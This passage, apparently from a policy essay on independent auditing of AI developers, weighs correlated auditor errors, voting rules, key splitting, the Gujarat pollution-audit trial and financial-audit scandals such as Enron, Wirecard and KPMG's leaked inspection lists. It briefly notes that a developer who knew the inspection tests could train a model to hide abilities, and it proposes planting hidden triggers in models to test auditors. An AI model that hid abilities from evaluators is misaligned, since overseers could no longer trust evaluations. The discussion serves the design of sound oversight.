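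where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For the ten judges this gives 3.5. Adding judges can never push the figure above 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.2 a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five. In the example with the 10% common cause, the correlation between two auditors' captures is 0.29, and five auditors are worth about 2.3. The formula measures independent evidence and does not predict how often a majority will be right.

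Using models from different vendors may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right more than 90% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more errors, though models from the same developer shared more than models from different developers. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the number of independent judges the group was worth from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three leading models was right slightly more often than that of the mixed group, 93.3% of the time against 91.5%. A weak but independent auditor may be more useful for flagging possible violations than for voting on them.

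### Programs and guards that disappointed

People also make the same mistakes without talking to each other. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

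The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two tests, eight programs failed. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and programs from the two universities failed on some of the same tests. For example, more than one student knew that three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is zero, but forgot that the same is true if the angle is 180 degrees.

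Some dangerous abilities are probably also harder to bring out than others, and several honest auditors would then miss the same ones. The figure of 0.00032 doesn't include this risk, because it was calculated as if every auditor who escapes capture finds the violation.

Knight and Leveson cautioned that they had studied one small program, and they thought that more versions might still achieve the required reliability. Supporters of N-version programming still attacked the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* describes the experiment as a test of one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures.

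Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. They counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently, and changing the vendor or the programming language did not remove the overlap. Voting still helped a great deal. Average failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and the worst result fell from 10,469 to 419. By analogy, extra auditors should protect well against one unusually bad auditor but poorly against a mistake that the whole profession makes.

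A regulator could deliberately choose auditors who differ from one another. Knight and Leveson pointed out that hardware engineers search for failure modes their backups share and change the design to remove them, rather than trusting chance to make the backups different. A regulator could likewise pick auditors with different funders and home countries, and have one attack the model while another retrains it and a third reads the developer's logs. Auditors using different methods may still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. And if each method can reveal only one sort of violation, only one of five auditors using different methods could catch any given violation.

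Unlike programs, auditors know about each other and may change their behaviour. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that adding guards to nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001 could make the sites less secure. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* gives Sagan's three reasons: each new guard may be an insider who helps the attackers, guards make less effort when they count on their colleagues, and managers who feel safer take more risks. In an AI audit, a fifth auditor is another possible source of leaks. It may also test less thoroughly because four others are testing, and the developer may release a riskier model because five auditors have passed it.

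Some evidence supports the first two of these effects. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, cite a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, describes how NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman only suspected that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

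How much lost effort matters depends on how quickly guards become less effective as more are added, which nobody has tested. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If one effective guard is enough to stop an attack, two guards stop 84% of attacks, five stop 56% and six stop none. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead multiplied each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 for every colleague added, in which case five guards stop 92%. Bunn noted that no public data could settle which model was right, and that a larger force makes it possible to require two people for critical tasks. At a 2017 event recorded in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), Sagan said his exchange with Bunn had been theoretical and had made them both notice how little good empirical work existed.

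Ghaffarzadegan simulated the three effects with assumed values. Only the insiders made extra guards counterproductive, although lost effort made the insider problem worse. Security recovered when managers' capacity to supervise guards grew with the number of guards. If the same holds for AI audits, the body that licenses and inspects auditors needs more staff whenever it licenses more auditors.

### How many objections should stop a release

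So far a single honest auditor has been enough to expose a violation. A regulator could instead require a majority of the five auditors, or all five, to object before it stops a release. To compare these rules, suppose each auditor also has a 0.05 chance of wrongly objecting to a safe model.

| Objections needed to stop a release | Violation missed, if independent | Violation missed, with a 10% common cause | Safe model stopped | Auditors who must stay silent to hide a violation | Auditors who must object to stop a safe model |
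|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 5 | 1 |
| Three | 0.058 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 3 | 3 |
| Five | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.0000003 | 1 | 5 |

The last two columns add up to six, one more than the number of auditors, so any rule that makes it harder to hide a violation also makes it easier to block a safe model. A single auditor can extort money from an innocent developer if one objection is enough to block a model, while a developer can hide a violation by bribing just one auditor if all five must object.

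A regulator could avoid part of this trade-off by letting one objection trigger a new test and stopping the release only if another team reproduces the result. This would delay about a quarter of safe models but block few of them. For soft evidence, which another team cannot reproduce, a majority vote may be the best available rule.

A majority rule is also more vulnerable than a one-objection rule when only some of the auditors depend on each other. Suppose three of the five share a funder that has a 10% chance of capturing all three. Under the majority rule, a violation goes unpunished with probability 0.15, the same as if all five shared the funder. If one objection is enough, the probability is only about 0.004, because the other two auditors would also have to fail.

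Auditors who can object may still talk each other out of objecting. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, ran a bribery game with 192 participants. A player could offer a bribe, and an official could accept it and return a favour that harmed outsiders. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time when one official decided. When two officials had to agree, 42% to 47% succeeded, compared with the roughly 6% expected if they had decided independently. Officials who disagreed could exchange messages, and Schikora concluded that pairs were better at working out how to profit from a lasting relationship with the briber. These were ten-round games with small stakes, and related evidence is mixed. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put two people on the briber's side instead and found no effect in a single round but lower bribes over repeated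 rounds. An easy precaution would be to have each auditor file its findings with the regulator before it learns what the others found.

### Sharing out the secrets

Opening secrets can require more auditors than raising an alarm does. The developer could encrypt the model weights and use secret sharing to split the key among the five auditors, so that any three pieces together reveal the key but fewer than three do not. A leak would then require three bad auditors, and its probability would fall from 0.23 to about 0.0012.

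The drawback of this 3-of-5 rule is that three auditors can stop the audit by refusing to use their pieces. If captured auditors refuse whenever that suits the developer, they stop it with probability 0.058, or 0.15 with the common cause. Requiring only two pieces would reduce the 0.058 to 0.007 but raise the chance of a leak to 0.023. A refusal is at least visible, and the developer has no reason to want one if the regulator forbids release until the audit is complete.

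When the key is split among auditors, the chance of a leak also depends on how independent they are. If all five auditors store their pieces with one cloud provider, and thieves have a 2% chance of breaking into it, the probability of a leak rises from 0.12% to 2.1%. Coercion can also compromise several keyholders at once. Bunn and Sagan describe a 2004 robbery at the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where it took two managers to open the vault. The thieves kidnapped the families of both and left with £26 million. Splitting the key protects the weights only while they stay locked, because anyone who handles the unlocked model may be able to copy it.

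Dividing the audit into compartments gives each auditor less to leak, but if only one auditor sees each part of the evidence, the chance of missing a violation in that part returns to 0.2. Assigning two auditors to each part lowers that chance to 0.04, or 0.136 with the common cause, and makes the chance that a given part leaks 0.098. The chance of a leak from at least one of the five auditors is still 0.23, but a leak from one auditor exposes only part of the evidence.

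Compartments can also hide a violation that is visible only when someone combines information from two of them. Before an army psychiatrist killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009, two offices of an American counter-terrorism task force knew that he had exchanged emails with a suspected terrorist. According to Bunn and Sagan, each office wrongly thought the other was monitoring his messages. In the invented grid audit, one auditor might see the model complete four intrusion tasks while another reads minutes in which managers tell the board that it completed none. Someone has to compare the two, but that person needs the number of completed tasks, not the prompts or the weights, so the comparison need not expose the most dangerous secrets. However, the developer would gain more from this coordinator's silence than from any single auditor's, so at least two people from unconnected organisations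 should do the job.

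## Experiments that changed who chooses and pays the auditor

Economic models suggest that audited companies should neither choose nor pay their auditors, but they cannot show how much more accurate this would make audit reports. The most thorough test was a two-year field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator and describe in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

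### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat's High Court introduced outside pollution audits in 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and report to the plant and the regulator. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports risked losing its certificate. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

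The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, of which 233 were randomly assigned to new rules and 240 stayed under the old ones. The researchers picked an auditor at random for each of the 233 plants, and the plant had to accept that auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, at the same spot and with the same methods, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the fund based pay on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

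Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules, whose auditors did not know this could happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare reports with back-checks in both groups.

| | Old rules: auditors' reports | Old rules: back-checks | New rules: auditors' reports | New rules: back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
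| Readings of all pollutants at or under the limit | about 85% | 56% | about 67% | about 62% |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for soot and dust, but 59% of back-checks exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, while the back-checks were spread widely. If the clustering had come from plants cleaning up only as much as the law requires, the back-checks would have clustered there too. The back-checks also included more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors who only lowered bad readings would have left the good ones alone, so many had probably invented their numbers.

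Advance notice does not explain why the gap between auditors' reports and back-checks was much smaller under the new rules. Plants under both sets of rules knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters that day, which would make a surprise visit look worse by comparison. Across all pollutants, the excess of readings that auditors reported as legal fell from about 29 percentage points to about 5, a drop of 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new rules, as the remaining cluster of soot and dust readings shows.

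One mismatch between an auditor's reading and a back-check proves little, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day. The trial's accuracy score therefore averaged the differences over nine pollutants, letting readings that were too high offset readings that were too low. This tended to cancel out random errors but not consistent under-reporting.

### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, although the evidence for water alone is weak. The difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the overall result. When Duflo and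 colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the overall reduction was only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were mostly the dirtiest ones. The regulator also treated these plants most severely. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded a limit tenfold, but in less than 10% of those against plants just over the limit.

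A parallel part of the trial supports the view that better information helps only when penalties follow. Retired officials raised the number of government inspections at randomly chosen plants from two to four a year. The regulator cited those plants for more violations, but the preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to one of its funders, shows no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was about 0.1 standard deviations, so a modest benefit remains possible.

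### Which part of the reform did the work

The trial cannot show which part of the reform produced the results, because every plant under the new rules got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that the parts depend on one another. Auditors who earn more but face no back-checks can keep the money or share it with the plant. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency stays valuable even with back-checks. Random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

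In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Over the whole trial, firms working under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a legal reading at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules. The improvement therefore did not come from better auditors joining the scheme or from higher incomes making auditors more honest in general.

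The bonus may also have improved reporting. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules declined steadily during the first year, then jumped when the bonus began, by 0.26 standard deviations relative to plants under the old rules, where reports stayed flat. Duflo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that paying for accuracy had its own effect. But all the auditors under the new rules became eligible at the same time, so the estimate depends on how the earlier trend would have continued without the bonus. The researchers had also shown each auditor how the accuracy formula applied to its first-year readings, and learning how closely they were being watched might have led auditors to report more honestly even without a bonus.

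The regulator approved the new rules in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the trial. According to J-PAL, the research centre whose economists ran the trial, software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March 2015, so officials have no say in who audits whom (*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*). Plants pay a fixed price. The guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*). The regulator was still assigning auditors at random for 2020–21 (Simpliance, *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders*, 2020).

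The random draw remained in place, but India's national auditor, the CAG, criticised the reports in *Air Pollution Control by Government of Gujarat* (2022) for not assessing how much pollution an industry could cause, and noted that the public could not see the information. The reports also lacked data on chimney emissions, according to Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning*. An independent auditor is of limited use if the report omits what the regulator needs to know. J-PAL gives no back-check results from the statewide scheme, though these would be the best evidence on whether auditors stayed honest after the researchers left. Duflo and colleagues warned that the back-checkers might eventually collude with the auditors.

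### Bias, competition and familiarity

Other researchers have studied individual parts of the Gujarat package. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. Half of them read that the company in the case had hired them, and they approved its accounts 29% of the time. The other half read that an outside investor had hired them, and they approved the accounts 21% of the time. The clients were imaginary and nobody could earn anything by pleasing them, so a real client would probably have more influence.

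In a second experiment, 112 volunteers worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a company and an adviser to each. The advisers also made a private estimate of the company's value, and earned a bonus if it came close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had suggested. Sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The advisers thought their roles had shifted their estimates by less than $1 million. Some advisers earned a flat fee, while others' pay depended on the sale price or on their client's goodwill, but the type of pay made no significant difference to the bias. With only 56 advisers, Moore and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect.

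These advisers resemble the captured lead auditor in the grid audit, who believed the report. A flat fee did not make them impartial, because they still worked for one side. The Gujarat auditors also had a flat fee, but they no longer worked for the plant. In a third experiment, advisers who never met their client favoured it by $1.4 million on average, compared with $3.5 million for the rest. The difference could be due to chance, but it suggests that keeping advisers from meeting their client might reduce bias.

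A fixed price also fails to keep inspectors honest if customers can go elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state set the price of a test, so stations could not compete by charging less, but they could compete by passing cars that should have failed. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

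Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood. Only 7% of cars failed, so each additional rival turned roughly one failure in a hundred into a pass. Newly opened stations responded most strongly to nearby rivals.

The stations' locations were not random, so areas with more competing stations might differ in other ways. Bennett and colleagues therefore looked at stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. Nearby rivals did not make these stations more lenient. The effect was also concentrated in cars from before the 2001 model year, for which the rules made it easier to hide a fault by erasing the car's stored error codes. Both results suggest that stations cheated to keep customers. If AI developers choose their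 own auditors, licensing more audit firms could also make audits more lenient, because each new firm gives a developer another chance to find a lenient one.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) separated the effect of who pays the auditor from the effect of the auditor's familiarity with the factory. It studied 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one auditing company, and compared audits of the same factory over time. The average audit found 6.5 violations. Auditors reported 8% fewer when the factory or its agent paid instead of the brand that bought its goods, and 4% fewer when the team included somebody who had audited the factory before. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses found about one more violation.

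These are correlations, and nobody back-checked the factories, so a lower count could mean that conditions had improved. Short and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting for how many audits a factory had already had. The payment effect isn't directly comparable to the larger 80% drop in Gujarat, because the two numbers measure different things and the Gujarat reform changed much more than who paid.

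### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues estimated that the whole Gujarat reform cost around $1,300 per plant, including the plants' spending on cleaner equipment. An engineer with a sampling kit could back-check a chimney reading. A second team of AI auditors can repeat a successful intrusion test nearly as easily, but a judgement that a model would probably not deceive its operators is harder to check. Another honest team might try different situations and reach the opposite conclusion, and neither team would have a true value to compare its answer with, as the engineers did.

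This also limits the accuracy bonus. The Gujarat auditors could earn it only by matching a physical measurement. A bonus for agreeing with a second team's judgement would have the same weakness as SIGIL, a system that rewards auditors of AI agents' skills for voting with the majority.

Fixed fees are also harder to set for AI audits. In Gujarat, the fee covered a fixed list of measurements with known laboratory charges. Nobody can list in advance every test that a search for hidden AI abilities will need, so a flat fee rewards an auditor for stopping early.

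Random assignment needs a pool of auditors to draw from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, which offered more capacity than the trial could use. If there were only three qualified AI auditors, a developer could build relationships with all of them. Random assignment would still stop the developer from dismissing an auditor for a bad report, but it would not ensure that the auditor had no prior relationship with the developer.

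Frequent random reassignment would also expose a developer's secrets to more organisations. If a regulator picked one of five auditors at random every year, an average of 3.4 would have seen the developer's systems after five years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, and these would suit AI audits. The longer relationship might make auditors more lenient, as it seems to have done in the factories, so the regulator could keep the firm and replace some of its staff.

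Such a reform would be hard even to test in AI because there are so few developers. Suppose that AI auditors wrongly cleared a model 29% of the time under the old rules and 5% under the new ones, roughly the gap in Gujarat. A trial would need about 40 independent verdicts in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. There are too few leading developers to supply that many, because several verdicts on one developer are not independent.

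An equivalent AI trial could randomise audits of prepared models instead. Researchers would train a dangerous ability or a hidden trigger into half of a set of openly available models. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which the principal secretly changes something and watches whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute in pollution audits. Rahman's proposal may work better for AI, because researchers can alter a model much more easily than a factory and would know what the auditor should find without a second audit.

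Participants playing the developer would earn more when their model passed, which would give them a reason to put pressure on the auditor. Each audit team would examine several models under different rules:

1. The developer chooses and pays the team and can hire it again.
2. An outside body assigns the team and pays the same fee.
3. The outside body also announces random back-checks.
4. The team also earns a bonus for accuracy.

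Comparing each arrangement with the one before it would isolate the effect of a single change, which the Gujarat trial could not do. The same teams would work under all four arrangements, so differences in skill would matter less. Collecting 40 verdicts per arrangement would require 20 teams to examine eight models each. Even a trial of that size would probably detect only large effects, and it could easily miss the added effect of a bonus.

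Auditors should also estimate confidentially whether each model is dangerous and be paid for accuracy, as in the experiments by Moore and colleagues. If the public report is too lenient but the private estimate is correct, the auditor knowingly misreported. If both are too lenient under the first arrangement but not under the second, the auditor probably came to believe what suited the client. The trial could then distinguish collusion from capture, which ordinary back-checks cannot do.

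A planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose in training, and no research budget could match what a real developer would gain from a false report. A regulator could come closer to real conditions by randomising claims instead of companies. It would assign auditors to some of each developer's safety claims, let the developer choose auditors for others, and back-check a sample of both. But the two groups would soon affect each other. In Gujarat, audit firms seem to have reported more accurately at plants under the old rules after a recent back-check at one of them. In a field with a handful of audit firms, news of the first back-check would reach all of them, and the trial would then underestimate how much back-checks help.

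## The record of financial auditing

Researchers who study financial auditing can compare thousands of companies, which no trial of AI auditors could do. They also have more than twenty years of experience with a large reform that the US Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

### Enron and its consulting fees

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, audited Enron and also advised it. In 2000 it earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work, according to *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse*, a 2002 report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Some of its advice was about partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and Andersen then audited the transactions it had advised on. The Powers report (2002), commissioned by Enron's board, found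 that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on the LJM and Chewco partnerships alone.

Enron could leave Chewco out of its accounts only if outside investors supplied at least 3% of Chewco's capital, and they did not. In November 2001 Enron corrected four years of accounts, which removed more than $500 million of reported profit, and in December it filed for bankruptcy.

Some people at Andersen had seen the danger. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They kept Enron, and one of them noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, a partner in the group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters.

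Enron's fees were only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of some $9 billion, so the firm could have afforded to lose them, but the Houston office and its lead partner could not. An audit firm's income can therefore look diversified while the people who write the report depend on a single client.

Studies of other companies disagree about how much harm consulting fees do. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) examined 3,074 companies and found that those that bought more consulting from their auditor were more likely to meet or narrowly beat profit forecasts, a common sign of manipulated accounts. But DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied 1,158 companies in financial distress and found no significant link between consulting fees and whether the auditor warned of possible failure. Kinney,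 Palmrose and Scholz (2004) compared companies that later had to correct their accounts with similar companies that did not. They found no consistent link between corrections and the main services that Congress had by then banned, and companies that bought tax advice from their auditor had fewer corrections. Companies choose how much advice to buy, so none of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the fees. The case for a ban rests less on these studies than on Enron and on experiments such as those of Moore and colleagues, in which auditors favoured an imaginary client.

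### The repairs of 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 barred auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, the design of financial computer systems and the running of internal audits. An auditor that provided any of these would end up checking its own work. Auditors could still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approved it beforehand.

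The act also limited personal ties between auditors and clients. The lead partner and the reviewing partner on an audit must step down after five years, and rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, bar them from working for that client for another five. The firm itself can stay indefinitely, but it can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the previous year.

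Before the act, managers often chose the firm that would check their figures. The act gave this power to the audit committee, a group of directors who may not take other fees from the company. The committee also sets the auditor's pay and hears its disputes with management. The change is weaker than the Gujarat reform, because the company still pays the auditor and the directors still answer to shareholders, who may prefer flattering accounts. Enron had an audit committee, chaired by a former dean of Stanford's business school, and it did not prevent the fraud.

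The largest change was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that registers audit firms, sets their standards, inspects them and can fine or ban them. Until then the profession had mostly policed itself. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years. It is funded mainly by a levy on listed companies, so it does not depend on the goodwill of audit firms or an annual vote in Congress, although the SEC has to approve its budget.

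PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, the files in which auditors record what they checked. They assess whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The PCAOB publishes serious deficiencies but keeps criticism of the firm's internal quality controls private if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The PCAOB speech *Looking to the Future* describes this privacy as an incentive to make real improvements. The privacy also leaves investors unaware of the problems during the year the firm is given to fix them.

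PCAOB inspectors mostly judge the auditor's record of the work and do not repeat the work itself, so their inspections are not back-checks. An auditor can therefore pass by improving the record.

### Wirecard and the missing bank balance

None of these rules requires an auditor to ask the right person for proof. Wirecard, a German payments company, reported that trustees held €1.9 billion of its money, about a quarter of its balance sheet, in bank accounts in Asia. EY, another large accounting firm, had approved Wirecard's accounts for a decade. In June 2020 EY refused to sign the latest ones, after two banks in the Philippines said that documents showing the deposits were false. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

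For several years EY had relied on documents from the trustee and from Wirecard instead of getting confirmation directly from the bank in Singapore that supposedly held much of the money. KPMG, which Wirecard had hired for a special investigation, reported in April 2020 that it could not verify the balances. In 2023 the German auditor oversight body, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies and banks, but let it keep its existing clients.

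The same problem can arise when an AI auditor relies on a developer to say how much computing power a training run used, or whether the model behind the API is the one customers get. A cloud provider could confirm the computing power, as a bank can confirm a balance. No outside party can confirm which model customers get as easily, because the developer often controls every machine involved.

Wirecard also misled the people who should have supervised it. In 2019 Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares for two months and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had reported suspected fraud. These actions made it harder to challenge a false report, but they do not prove capture, since BaFin may have sincerely believed that speculators were attacking an honest company. The head of APAS bought Wirecard shares in 2020 while APAS was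 looking into EY's work, and lost the post after telling a parliamentary inquiry about the purchase.

### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits they examined in 2013 (46%), up from 34% a year earlier, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019). KPMG admitted the facts in that order. To improve its inspection results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official who had worked on the team that inspected the firm. Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet copied its confidential list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect in 2015. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, told him in his first week at the firm to remember where his paycheck came from.

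The 2015 list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the working papers for all but two of the audits on it. The SEC found no sign that anybody changed them. In 2016 the firm obtained the new list, and staff revised papers after the audit reports had come out. KPMG's inspection results improved substantially. The list leaked again in 2017, but people at the firm who learned of the leak told its leaders before anyone altered the files.

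Job prospects drove much of this. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, passed material to Sweet and then joined him at KPMG. A third official, Jeffrey Wada, allegedly supplied the later lists while looking for a job there, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). The hope of a job at the inspected firm led to the leak, although capture and leaks are often discussed as separate dangers. Cooling-off periods for inspectors would have addressed both.

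The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) also describes widespread cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Some staff lowered the pass mark so far that they could pass with fewer than a quarter of the answers correct.

Courts later threw out the criminal convictions. A jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud in 2019, and a judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*. Wire fraud requires the theft of property. The law firm King & Spalding explains that an appeals court ruled in another case in 2022 that advance news of a regulator's plans was not property, and that the government then conceded it had not shown the inspection lists to be property either. Courts also threw out the convictions of those who had pleaded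 guilty. Holder had already served eight months, Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported.

A law on AI audits could avoid this gap by making it an offence to disclose planned inspections or test questions, whether or not they count as property. Such a leak would do more damage in AI because a developer that knew which abilities the inspectors would test could train its model to hide them, and the finished model might show no sign of it, whereas KPMG's staff had to edit dated files, which others could compare with earlier copies.

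### PwC Australia and the tax plans

In the PwC case, the leak came from an adviser to the government. Peter Collins, a tax partner at PwC Australia, signed a confidentiality agreement with the Australian Treasury on 11 December 2013 to join consultations on laws against tax avoidance by multinationals, according to the Australian Senate's *PwC* (2023). He signed two more in 2016 and 2018. Collins shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and abroad, who used it to win work from companies that the new laws would affect.

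One such law took effect on 1 January 2016. By April the tax office had noticed companies avoiding it (Australian Senate's *Timeline of events relevant to the committee's inquiry into the PwC matter*). The public learned of the leak only in January 2023, after a professional board had barred Collins from working as a tax agent for two years. Questions from senators led to the release of 144 pages of internal emails (Australian Parliament's *Chair's Foreword*). Jackson reported that PwC also gave the Senate a list of at least 67 current and former staff who may have known.

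The Senate committee found that PwC had earned at least A$2.5 million from the information (Government News, *Report finds ‘aggressive’, ‘deliberate’ strategy by PwC to misuse tax information*). The scheme put A$180 million of tax a year at risk, according to *PwC partners held ‘no regard for their obligation to confidentiality’* (Needs, 2023). PwC eventually lost far more than it gained. It dismissed eight partners, including a former chief executive, and sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

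A firm that had expected this outcome would not have taken the risk. But the partners who won the new clients benefited at once, while the firm faced the consequences years later. The leak was slow to come out even though many people knew about it. A deposit from the firm would do little to change this unless the individuals also had something to lose. AI evaluators who advise several developers are in a similar position, because one client's secrets can help them win or serve another.

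### Did inspections improve audits?

Researchers cannot directly observe audit quality, so they use indirect measures. One is how often auditors warn that a client may fail. Another is abnormal accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on estimates and is out of line with comparable companies. Large abnormal accruals may indicate manipulation, but an unusual business can also produce them.

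Inspection first drove out weak firms. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, DeFond and Lennox (2011) counted more than 600 small audit firms, each with fewer than 100 listed clients, that stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had worse records than the small firms that stayed, and their former clients were more likely to receive a warning of possible failure from the next auditor.

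Several foreign governments kept PCAOB inspectors out, so other researchers could compare audit firms that the PCAOB could inspect with firms that it could not. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, found that among auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, those open to inspection issued more warnings, reported more weaknesses in clients' internal controls and accepted less manipulation of profits. Aobdia and Shroff (2017), in *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share*, found that inspected auditors outside the United States gained 4% to 6% in market share from uninspected rivals once their inspection reports became public, apparently because some clients valued an inspected auditor.

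Investors also seem to have trusted inspected accounts more. Companies came under the inspection regime at different times, depending on their auditor and the end of their financial year. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) used these differences in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* and found that share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after inspections began. Together these studies make a good case that inspection helped, but they do not show whether it would work as well with a handful of auditors, since the clearest effect came from hundreds of weak firms leaving a crowded market.

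### Rotation, joint audits and signatures

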